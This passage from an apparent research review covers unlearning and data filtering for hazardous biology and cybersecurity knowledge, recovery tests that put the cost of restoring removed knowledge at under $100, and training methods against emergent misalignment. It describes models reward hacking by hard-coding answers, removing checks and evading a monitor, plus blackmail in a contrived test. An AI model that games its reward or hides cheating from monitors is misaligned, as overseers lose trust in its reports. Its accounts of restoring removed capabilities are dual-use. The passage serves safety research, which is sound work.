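A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 now moves to 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the hazardous text becomes harder to predict. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training can go on damaging the model long after the knowledge is gone. Developers usually combine this procedure with ordinary training on the retain set and stop early.

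MaxEnt, the unlearning method that Roland and colleagues used for comparison, avoids this by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads hazardous text. This goal has an end point, because a distribution can't be more even than uniform.

Both of these methods define their goal in terms of the model's output. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the activations inside the model. It also uses gradient steps, but its loss compares vectors at a chosen layer:

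L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

In this formula, h is the activation vector of the model in training, and h₀ is that of the frozen original model. The developer picks a random direction u at the start, c sets its length, and α balances the two terms. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards the random vector. The second keeps the activations on all other text where they were.

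Suppose the random target c·u is (0, 10), and two questions about pathogens produce the activations (3, 4) and (5, 1). Training moves both activations towards (0, 10). If it succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same vector for either question and have no information about which one the user asked. The answer becomes unreliable or meaningless, although the later layers may have changed very little.

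This may be why the effect is so easy to undo. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, RMU raised the loss on medical text far more than filtering did, but brief fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. A strong effect right after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

Chen and colleagues describe another group of methods that first look for where a model stores the knowledge in its weights or activations, then change only that part. These methods can only work well if they find the right part.

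Unlearning can interfere with a model's use of hazardous information in its prompt, which filtering can't do. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their models, with each question, the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could find the answer in the abstract. The researchers then added Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations on hazardous subjects, and the models could no longer use the abstract properly. Across their attacks, filtering and Circuit Breaking together held up better than either did alone.

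### Would filtering work on frontier models?

The largest models in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and some people who work on safeguards at frontier companies doubt that the results apply to their models. They argue that removing only text about weapons has little effect, because most of the relevant knowledge is ordinary chemistry and biology, and that removing enough of that knowledge would make the model much less useful to scientists. The small drop in Anthropic's study is consistent with this argument.

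OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, especially for hazardous biology, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues report that an evaluation by Wallace and others found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that results depend heavily on how the filtering is implemented, but companies publish too little about their filters for anyone to find out which details matter.

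Larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering training data could grow with model size up to a point and then shrink, once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few dangerous documents the filter misses. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model with a search tool from looking up what was removed.

Defenders of filtering answer that the measured trends go the other way. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size in medicine, in viral proteins and in the three subjects that Roland and colleagues removed (cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp). O'Brien and colleagues reduced scores on hazardous biology questions to chance with only a minor effect on general biology questions. Few users need expert virology, and a developer could serve those few with a separate version. Rathi and Radford point out that a model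 with search tools but no background knowledge has to reason at length about what it finds, which gives a monitor more text in which to spot misuse.

That last reply works only if somebody is monitoring the model, so it doesn't apply to open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can decide that classifiers around the model protect it better than filtering its training data would, and with less loss of useful scientific knowledge. An open-weight developer can't rely on those classifiers, so even a filter that only delays an ability may be worth having. Marosi and Antal's filtered models kept improving even as they fell further behind unfiltered ones. The widening gap is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker cares about what a model can do, not how it compares with an unfiltered one. To settle the question, a developer would have to train a frontier-sized model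 with and without the filter and give both versions search tools and long practical tasks. The experiments so far have mostly measured loss and performance on exam questions.

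## Testing whether removed knowledge can be restored

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so a low score on a hazardous biology exam applies only to the model as its developer released it. Researchers therefore also run recovery tests, which measure how much further training it takes to restore the lost ability. In these tests, recovery takes several times more training after filtering or SGTM than after unlearning. Even so, AISI estimates that recovery took less than $100 of computing time in two of the largest tests of filtering.

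### How a recovery test works

A recovery test needs a reference model with the same size and training as the altered model but without the intervention. For unlearning, the reference is the model before unlearning. For filtering, the tester has to train a second model from scratch on unfiltered data, which is one reason most of the evidence comes from small models.

The tester then trains the altered model on material about the removed subject and measures its performance at fixed intervals. The model has recovered when it scores at least as well as the reference. Suppose the reference answers 50 per cent of the questions correctly and the altered model 30 per cent. The altered model reaches 41 per cent after 500 steps, 47 per cent after 1,000 and 51 per cent after 1,500. Recovery therefore takes between 1,000 and 1,500 steps. If the model had reached 50 per cent at the first measurement,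 the tester would know only that recovery takes 500 steps or fewer. If it had never reached 50 per cent, the tester would know only that recovery takes longer than the test lasted.

The result also depends on how the tester measures performance. O'Brien and colleagues tried to get correct answers from their filtered models by disturbing the activations directly. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for them, but failed when the models had to complete a statement. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions might have concluded that the filter had left the knowledge in place.

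A model may also recover removed knowledge slowly just because it is worse at everything. SGTM leaves a slightly weaker model than filtering does, so Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages of recovery, the SGTM model followed the same path as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's small lead over weak filtering may therefore come partly from the SGTM model's lower general ability.

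### Steps, tokens, computation and dollars

Shilov and colleagues provide the main comparison on a single scale, using a 254-million-parameter model from which they had removed biology knowledge. After RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, the model needed 50 training steps to catch up with the reference model. It needed 325 steps after weak filtering and 350 after either strict filtering or SGTM. Anthropic reports that GRAM, the method with a deletable module for each subject, also resisted recovery about as well as filtering did.

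Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because a step can cover any amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps of about 30,000 tokens each. Shilov and colleagues' test after SGTM ran for 350 steps, each covering 260,000 tokens of biology and as much other text. The longer test therefore had 29 times as many steps but less than twice as many tokens.

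Token counts leave out the size of the model. A common rule of thumb for the computation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Recovering the biology knowledge removed by SGTM took 92 million biology tokens and 92 million other tokens. For a model with 254 million parameters, C is therefore about 6 × 254 million × 184 million, or 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, assume that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 34 per cent of its peak speed and rents for $4 an hour. On those assumptions, the recovery would take 14 minutes and cost 93 cents.

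| Model and removed subject | Intervention | Tokens on the subject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 million parameters, Wikipedia biology | RMU | 13 million | about $0.13 |
| 254 million parameters, Wikipedia biology | Weak filter | 85 million | about $0.86 |
| 254 million parameters, Wikipedia biology | Strict filter or SGTM | 92 million | about $0.93 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, hazardous biology | Filter | up to 305 million | under $100 |
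| 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | Filter | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | $47 to $79 |

The costs for the smallest model come from applying the same rule and prices to its token counts. Its three rows can be compared directly. The other two rows differ in subject, architecture and measure of success, so they show roughly how large the cost is but can't be used to rank the filters.

The two groups also interpret the 6.9-billion-parameter result differently. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of further training. Maiwald and colleagues treat the same figures as an upper limit on the training needed for recovery, and estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on an H200 chip, or $50. If some of the ability was still missing at the end, full recovery would cost more, but probably not much more, since O'Brien and colleagues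 themselves describe the cost of a few thousand extra steps as very small.

These prices exclude the training material. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific documents that other researchers had assembled for WMDP. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless. An attacker would have to find and recognize the dangerous material, which takes expertise. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to become the main obstacle, though they concede that nobody knows how good the material has to be. The prices also exclude failed runs and the skill needed to train a model, which Maiwald and colleagues think some attackers may still lack.

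### Recovery in protein models

Protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker who wants to restore a protein model's removed knowledge does not face the same shortage of data. The most detailed test of this case is an October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues. They trained a reference model on unfiltered data at each of five sizes (8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters). Each model was trained on about 315 billion tokens, most of them single amino acids.

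They built four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| Filter removes proteins from | Share of training sequences removed |
|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11 per cent |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells | 0.26 per cent |
| All viruses | 0.88 per cent |
| All viruses, plus close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms | 4.8 per cent |

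At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The extra effect of a broad filter grew with model size. The only models trained at 3 billion parameters were the unfiltered one and those using the two broadest filters.

The damage was mostly limited to viral proteins. The loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for viral proteins at 650 million parameters. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering out all viruses lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. They found no significant drop in the smaller models, which were poor at the task even without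 filtering.

They then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filters had removed. Converted at the study's prices, full recovery cost:

| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Ranking viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1.00 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

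Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer tokens to catch up, because they learn more from each step. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had left them further behind, which outweighed their faster learning. Even so, the largest model caught up after at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 1/240 of its original training.

The $79 figure is for the group that took longest to recover, which consists of viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. Restoring the 650-million-parameter model's performance on pathogens from official biosecurity lists cost $4 to $6. Its performance on influenza A had recovered by the first measurement, at a cost of $2 or less. The model had lost little performance on influenza to begin with, so the low recovery cost partly reflects a filter that never worked well on that virus.

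The recovered models were close to the originals in other ways too. After the researchers trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins held out from this training. The recovery made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, and they remained somewhat behind the originals on a few individual viruses.

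Part of the ability returned without any viral data. Fine-tuning the filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, but an attacker cares more about how much ability returns than about the remaining gap. Recovering the rest required sequences from the right virus family, because the models generalized poorly from one family to another. Maiwald and colleagues therefore see more promise in restricting access to the most dangerous sequences, which would also make recovery harder.

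The experiments covered only one family of models, with one run per configuration. They measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, and no established method converts such a score into a risk of harm. Other methods might restore the ability with fewer resources, since the experiments tested only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

Two groups had already tested a filtered biological model, Evo 2, in 2025. Its developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans. Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities that someone could misuse. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. The improvement could therefore be a full recovery or a small part of one.

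In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Wei, Che and colleagues trained linear probes on Evo 2's internal representations. The probes recovered information about viral properties that the filter was supposed to keep out. This does not show that Evo 2 had learned about the viruses themselves, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may combine those labels with features that the model learned from other organisms.

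The protein study also tested a probe trained only on non-viral proteins to predict which parts of a folded protein touch. On viral proteins, the probe was just 2.8 percentage points less precise when reading the filtered 3-billion-parameter model than the unfiltered one. Much of what a probe finds in a filtered model may therefore be general biology that no filter for viruses would remove.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

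A model that fails an exam may lack the knowledge, or it may contain the knowledge in a form that no longer reaches its answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) states the difference in terms of information theory. Let S be the sensitive fact, H the model's internal activations and Y its output. The mutual information I(S; H) is the amount, in bits, by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the fact. The model computes its output from the activations, so the output can't contain more information about the fact than they do:

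I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; H)

A model's output can contain much less information than its middle layers. Picking the right one of four equally likely answers takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The middle layers may carry both bits while the final layers give every answer a probability of 25 per cent. The output then carries zero bits about the right answer, and the model scores on a multiple-choice exam as if it were guessing.

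The paper derives an upper limit on the information about a fact in the model's output and a lower limit on the information about it in the activations. The upper limit can be very small, and the lower limit depends only on the layers before the final decoding stage. A method that changes only the decoding stage therefore can't erase the fact. But RMU and many other methods also change earlier layers, so the argument shows that a method can hide a fact without erasing it, but not that any particular method does.

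The easiest test is to rephrase the questions. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed the standard tests of forgetting but revealed supposedly forgotten information in response to changed questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives a maximum success rate of 84.3 per cent. The method needs no access to the weights, so it also matters for closed models.

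In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on general encyclopedia articles. Such unrelated text can't teach hazardous biology, so if the ability returns, the model must have had it all along. Circuit Breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous subjects, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is better evidence than the 10,000-step test that filtering had kept the knowledge out, because the articles could not have supplied the answers.

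Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They trained an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on others that nobody could work out from the first set. If a developer removes 100 unrelated facts and an attacker teaches the model 50 of them, a model that has lost the knowledge should still have to guess the other 50. In their test, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

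The speed of relearning can also help show whether knowledge was removed or only hidden. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion tokens in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia dataset, or about 137 million tokens. After filtering or SGTM, the model needed around two thirds as much biology text to catch up. After RMU it needed less than a tenth, which is hard to explain if the model was learning the subject from scratch. A model that already knows English and chemistry may still learn biology quickly, so fast recovery suggests, but does not prove, that the knowledge was hidden.

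### Evidence from individual neurons

Researchers can also look for a mechanism that hides the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied open-weight models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared each neuron before and after unlearning, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

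凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work, reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

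The knowledge was hidden in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger, setting off a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam produced models of this kind. In other models, including those that had undergone gradient ascent, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the layers near the output suppress it. In these models, neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became more strongly active, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

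The researchers tested these explanations by reversing the changes. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again. For two methods, cancelling a shift along one direction in the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. A few dozen neurons or one direction could hardly store the answers to hundreds of different questions, so most of the knowledge must have remained elsewhere in the network.

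This is stronger evidence than fast relearning that the knowledge was hidden, because the researchers found a mechanism and changed the answers by reversing it. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model that can pick the right answer may not be able to carry out an attack. The nine models that did not rank the correct answer first on most questions may have lost the knowledge, or it may be hidden in a way that this test misses.

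For every method in this area, a single successful recovery using unrelated text shows that the knowledge was still present, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it was gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that the field can't yet certify that any deployed unlearning method has removed knowledge. It calls for tests by attackers who know which method the developer used and adapt their attacks to it.

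### Does a sevenfold advantage matter when recovery is cheap?

In Shilov and colleagues' small model, SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU amounts to about 80 cents of computing time. Larger models cost more to restore, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. If computing power were the only obstacle, none of the interventions would stop a determined attacker, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

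Filtering has a larger advantage when the training material is scarce. A small amount of text, sometimes on an unrelated subject, can restore hidden knowledge, whereas teaching a filtered model requires enough documents that contain the missing knowledge. Obtaining them could take months of expert work for weapons biology, but viral protein sequences are public and can be downloaded. Filtering therefore gives much less protection for viral proteins unless governments or databases restrict the most dangerous sequences.

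The cost of recovery may also rise with scale. If recovery always took 1/240 of the original training, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $400,000 to restore, which is too much for most individuals but affordable for a state. In the protein study, the share of the original training needed for recovery grew with model size, but the largest model had only 3 billion parameters. The trend may not hold for language models, since Rathi and Radford found no such growth in theirs.

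An attacker may not need to restore all the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that no combination of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put a relevant document in the prompt. An attacker could also download an unfiltered model of similar ability. As long as such a model exists, how hard it is to restore the filtered one makes little difference to the overall risk, although it still matters for a developer whose model would be the most capable available.

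Recovery tests are useful for closed models too, even though outsiders can't fine-tune the weights directly. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model which withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour. A developer could use this resistance as evidence that a new jailbreak will not expose a dangerous ability. A developer that already has a reference model and suitable training material can repeat the test before every release with few additional resources.

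## Preventing bad behaviour from being learned in later training

Post-training can teach a model bad habits along with useful skills. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers, often written by another model, and an answer that solves a maths problem correctly may also flatter the user. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that score well, but a model can score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the score depends on passing tests, it can write a program that just prints the results the tests expect.

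The effects of later training can spread beyond the original task, as in emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice, although their training examples contained none of this. A developer who wants only the useful skill can delete the bad examples, change what the model learns from them, or add good ones.

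### Why filtering fine-tuning data often fails

Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, and not from reinforcement learning, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. Deleting the SFT answers that show an unwanted trait therefore looks like the obvious remedy, but the same team found that it often works surprisingly badly. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three traits that are much stronger in Gemini 3 Flash than in Olmo 3, an open model:

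- negative emotion, when a tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong
- date confusion, when the model summarizes documents from 2026 and doubts that it is really 2026
- blackmail, in a highly contrived test scenario

The team considered seven explanations. The filter might miss mild examples of a trait, and training on them might lead the model to show stronger forms. The remaining answers might carry the trait in a way readers can't see, which is called subliminal learning. The model might infer what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers and adopt its whole character, either one it knows from pretraining or one it pieces together from the SFT data. The prompts might give too little guidance for the test situation, so that the model falls back on its pretraining. Certain prompts might cause the trait regardless of who answers them. Finally, pretraining might have fixed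 the trait so firmly that no SFT data could change it.

To narrow these down, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, varied the teacher (the model that writes the answers), and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from other models. Answers from two further models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, confirmed the pattern. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so the answers must have caused most of the difference. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher.

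The next experiment compared replacing answers with deleting them. One of the two teachers had mentioned a date on 734 of the 10,000 prompts. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same contrast for blackmail with 540 prompts on which a teacher had role-played. Their explanation is that after a deletion the model still learns the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining answers, whereas a replacement teaches it what to do instead.

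The blackmail result needs some caution, because Olmo rarely noticed the opportunity for blackmail and may have lacked the ability. The researchers also could not identify which of the remaining answers carry the traits. Many of them may carry blackmail, because using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts that involved a refusal was enough to increase it.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than before, and filtering the training data for mentions of cats could not have prevented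 this.

Even a very good reader might find nothing wrong with any single sequence, because part of the signal can lie in the statistics of the whole dataset. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

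Google DeepMind counts its own results as evidence against subliminal learning as a cause of Gemini's traits. The original experiments found transfer only when teacher and student started from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models. But Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different initial weights, though it was much weaker. Among students that preferred the target animal more than any control student did, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text.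 Different initial weights therefore make subliminal learning a less likely cause of Gemini's traits, but they don't rule it out.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA and varied its rank, which sets how many parameters the adapter has. Transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The word "artifact" in their title is too strong, though, since Tang, Anand and Paulo observed transfer without LoRA. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At one rank, a student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9 per cent without one, close to the 8.9 per cent of an untrained model. A developer should therefore test for inherited traits under the same system prompt that the training data used,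 or the test may miss them.

### Supplying the bad trait during training

Two methods leave the bad examples in the data but supply the bad trait from outside the weights while the model trains on those examples. Fitting the examples then requires less change to the weights toward that trait. The developer stops supplying the trait when training ends.

Preventative steering supplies the trait as a direction in the activations. Runjin Chen and others proposed it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the formula:

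during training: h̃ = h + εv; afterwards: h

Here v is the direction for the trait, found by the averaging method, and ε sets the strength. Suppose a model's activation has a component of 3 along v, and the training answers would be easiest to predict if the component were 5. Ordinary training raises it towards 5. If the developer adds 2, the sum is already 5, so training no longer raises the component. If the developer adds 3, the sum is 6, and training lowers the model's own component to 2, so the model shows less of the trait than it did at the start once the developer stops adding the vector.

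Grant and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind in real training. When the model trained on malicious answers, the gradient ordinarily pushed its activations further along the "evil" direction, but with preventative steering it pushed them back. This reversal isn't the whole explanation, because steering still gave some protection after the researchers removed the part of the gradient along that direction.

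Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Used in the same way, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task each dataset taught.

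Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same method independently and tried it on reward hacking. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a small Qwen model only on programs that hard-coded the answer to one visible test, using inoculation prompts that asked for such programs. When tested without these prompts, the model solved more problems properly and hacked less than a model trained on the same programs in the ordinary way. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before the fine-tuning, probably because the bad programs still taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

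Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the bad answers less surprising. If a model gives a hard-coded answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If an instruction to hard-code raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7 and training has less to correct. This suggests trying several instructions on the model before this training and keeping the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tested this in five cases. In four, they found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much bad behaviour an instruction brought out and how much protection it gave. In the fifth, the model hardly followed instructions at all, so the test could not distinguish between them. Small changes in wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

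Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B. They set the strengths so that the model could still learn a harmless habit from the same data, writing in capitals, about half of the time. After fine-tuning on extremely malicious answers, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice with no defence, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. Stronger settings prevented nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. When the model was already malicious, preventative steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with further training without a defence. Inoculation prompting lowered it by less than one point, so a developer who finds a bad habit halfway through training would do better with steering.

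Steering along the direction for one behaviour can also change others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models while fine-tuning them on data full of invented facts or flattery. General knowledge scores hardly changed. But steering along the direction for inventing facts cut the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, while the model still scored 77.3 per cent for inventing facts. Fine-tuning on invented facts had weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage. Steering along the flattery direction had small, mixed effects, and on Llama-3.1-8B it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

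### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculation prompting has been used in commercial training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and others that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in production reinforcement learning. But the model may still learn a rule about when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved on prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including harmless ones and even some with the opposite meaning. This conditional misalignment, as they call it, was weaker but still present when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

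A developer can't test every prompt, so it helps to know which ones are risky. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the bad behaviour the closer its activations are to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt on only part of the training data. On prompts that did not ask for the bad trait, models trained this way showed less of it than models trained with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

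Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a LoRA adapter trained only on examples of the bad trait. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real task. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. This works even for traits that no instruction brings out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it, and it left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompting did. On average over nine tests, though, the version that suppressed the bad trait most strongly also lost more of the desired one. The margins of error were too wide to show how much the adapters improve on the older methods.

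### GRAFT: routing reward hacks into weights that can be deleted

All of these methods require the developer to know the bad trait in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model finds its own ways to cheat, and the developer may have only a monitor that catches some of them. Developers usually subtract reward whenever the monitor flags an answer. A model trained this way can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

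*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy task. A model with 135 million parameters answers simple questions and gets a reward of 1.0 for each correct answer. On questions about colour, a flaw in the scoring adds 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags the last three words but not "indeed". When training penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" every time.

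Their method, GRAFT, applies gradient routing to a model that has already finished pretraining. The original weights stay frozen. Every feed-forward layer receives two new groups of neurons, a retain adapter for wanted behaviour and a forget adapter for unwanted behaviour. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The model, with both adapters on, writes a group of answers to each question, and the flawed scoring rewards them as usual.
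2. The monitor flags some of the answers but does not change their rewards.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which says how strongly to encourage or discourage it.
4. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength. All other answers update both adapters.
5. The model also practises with only the retain adapter on, and these "anchor" answers update only that adapter.

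After the last step, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The advantage in step 3 is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the unflagged answers) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards

Suppose the model answers the question "What colour is a banana?" four times. The unflagged answers have a mean reward of 1.05, and the standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.42.

| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Advantage | What it updates |
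|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 1.0 | No | −0.12 | Both adapters |
| "actually yellow" | 1.1 | Yes | +0.12 | Forget adapter |
| "indeed yellow" | 1.1 | No | +0.12 | Both adapters |
| "actually green" | 0.1 | Yes | −2.26 | Forget adapter |

"Actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" have the same advantage, so the model gains nothing by switching to the word that the monitor misses. With a penalty, the model would gain only by using "indeed". But the table also shows that the undetected "indeed yellow" still updates the retain adapter, which is a weakness because the honest answer counts as slightly below average in this group.

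Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the retain adapter still learns little cheating. First, if the model already earns the bonus with "actually", discovering "indeed" would raise its reward less. Second, if the forget adapter has learned to add such words in general, it already makes "indeed" likely, so the updates are smaller, as in inoculation. Third, the forget adapter may absorb most of the update, as the set-aside weights in SGTM seem to. The first reason can't explain the results on toy tasks in which the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training, and the researchers call their evidence for absorption weak.

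They trained the small model on six toy tasks of this kind. For the anchor answers, they used the same task with a penalty for flagged answers, so the retain adapter was partly exposed to the monitor. Using penalties alone or dropping the flagged answers produced models whose hacks almost all went undetected. GRAFT's models hacked less than those from any other method and were still better at the tasks than before training.

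### The test on Qwen3-8B

In the main experiment, the model solves a puzzle in which it must combine a list of numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. It returns a solution and a test program, and earns full reward if the solution passes the test. It can therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detects only the first method. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7 per cent of attempts.

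With a penalty, the model never returned an empty test, but in about 26 per cent of attempts it removed the check. The size of the penalty made little difference. Since the monitor no longer flagged anything, a developer who relied on it might have concluded that the model was honest.

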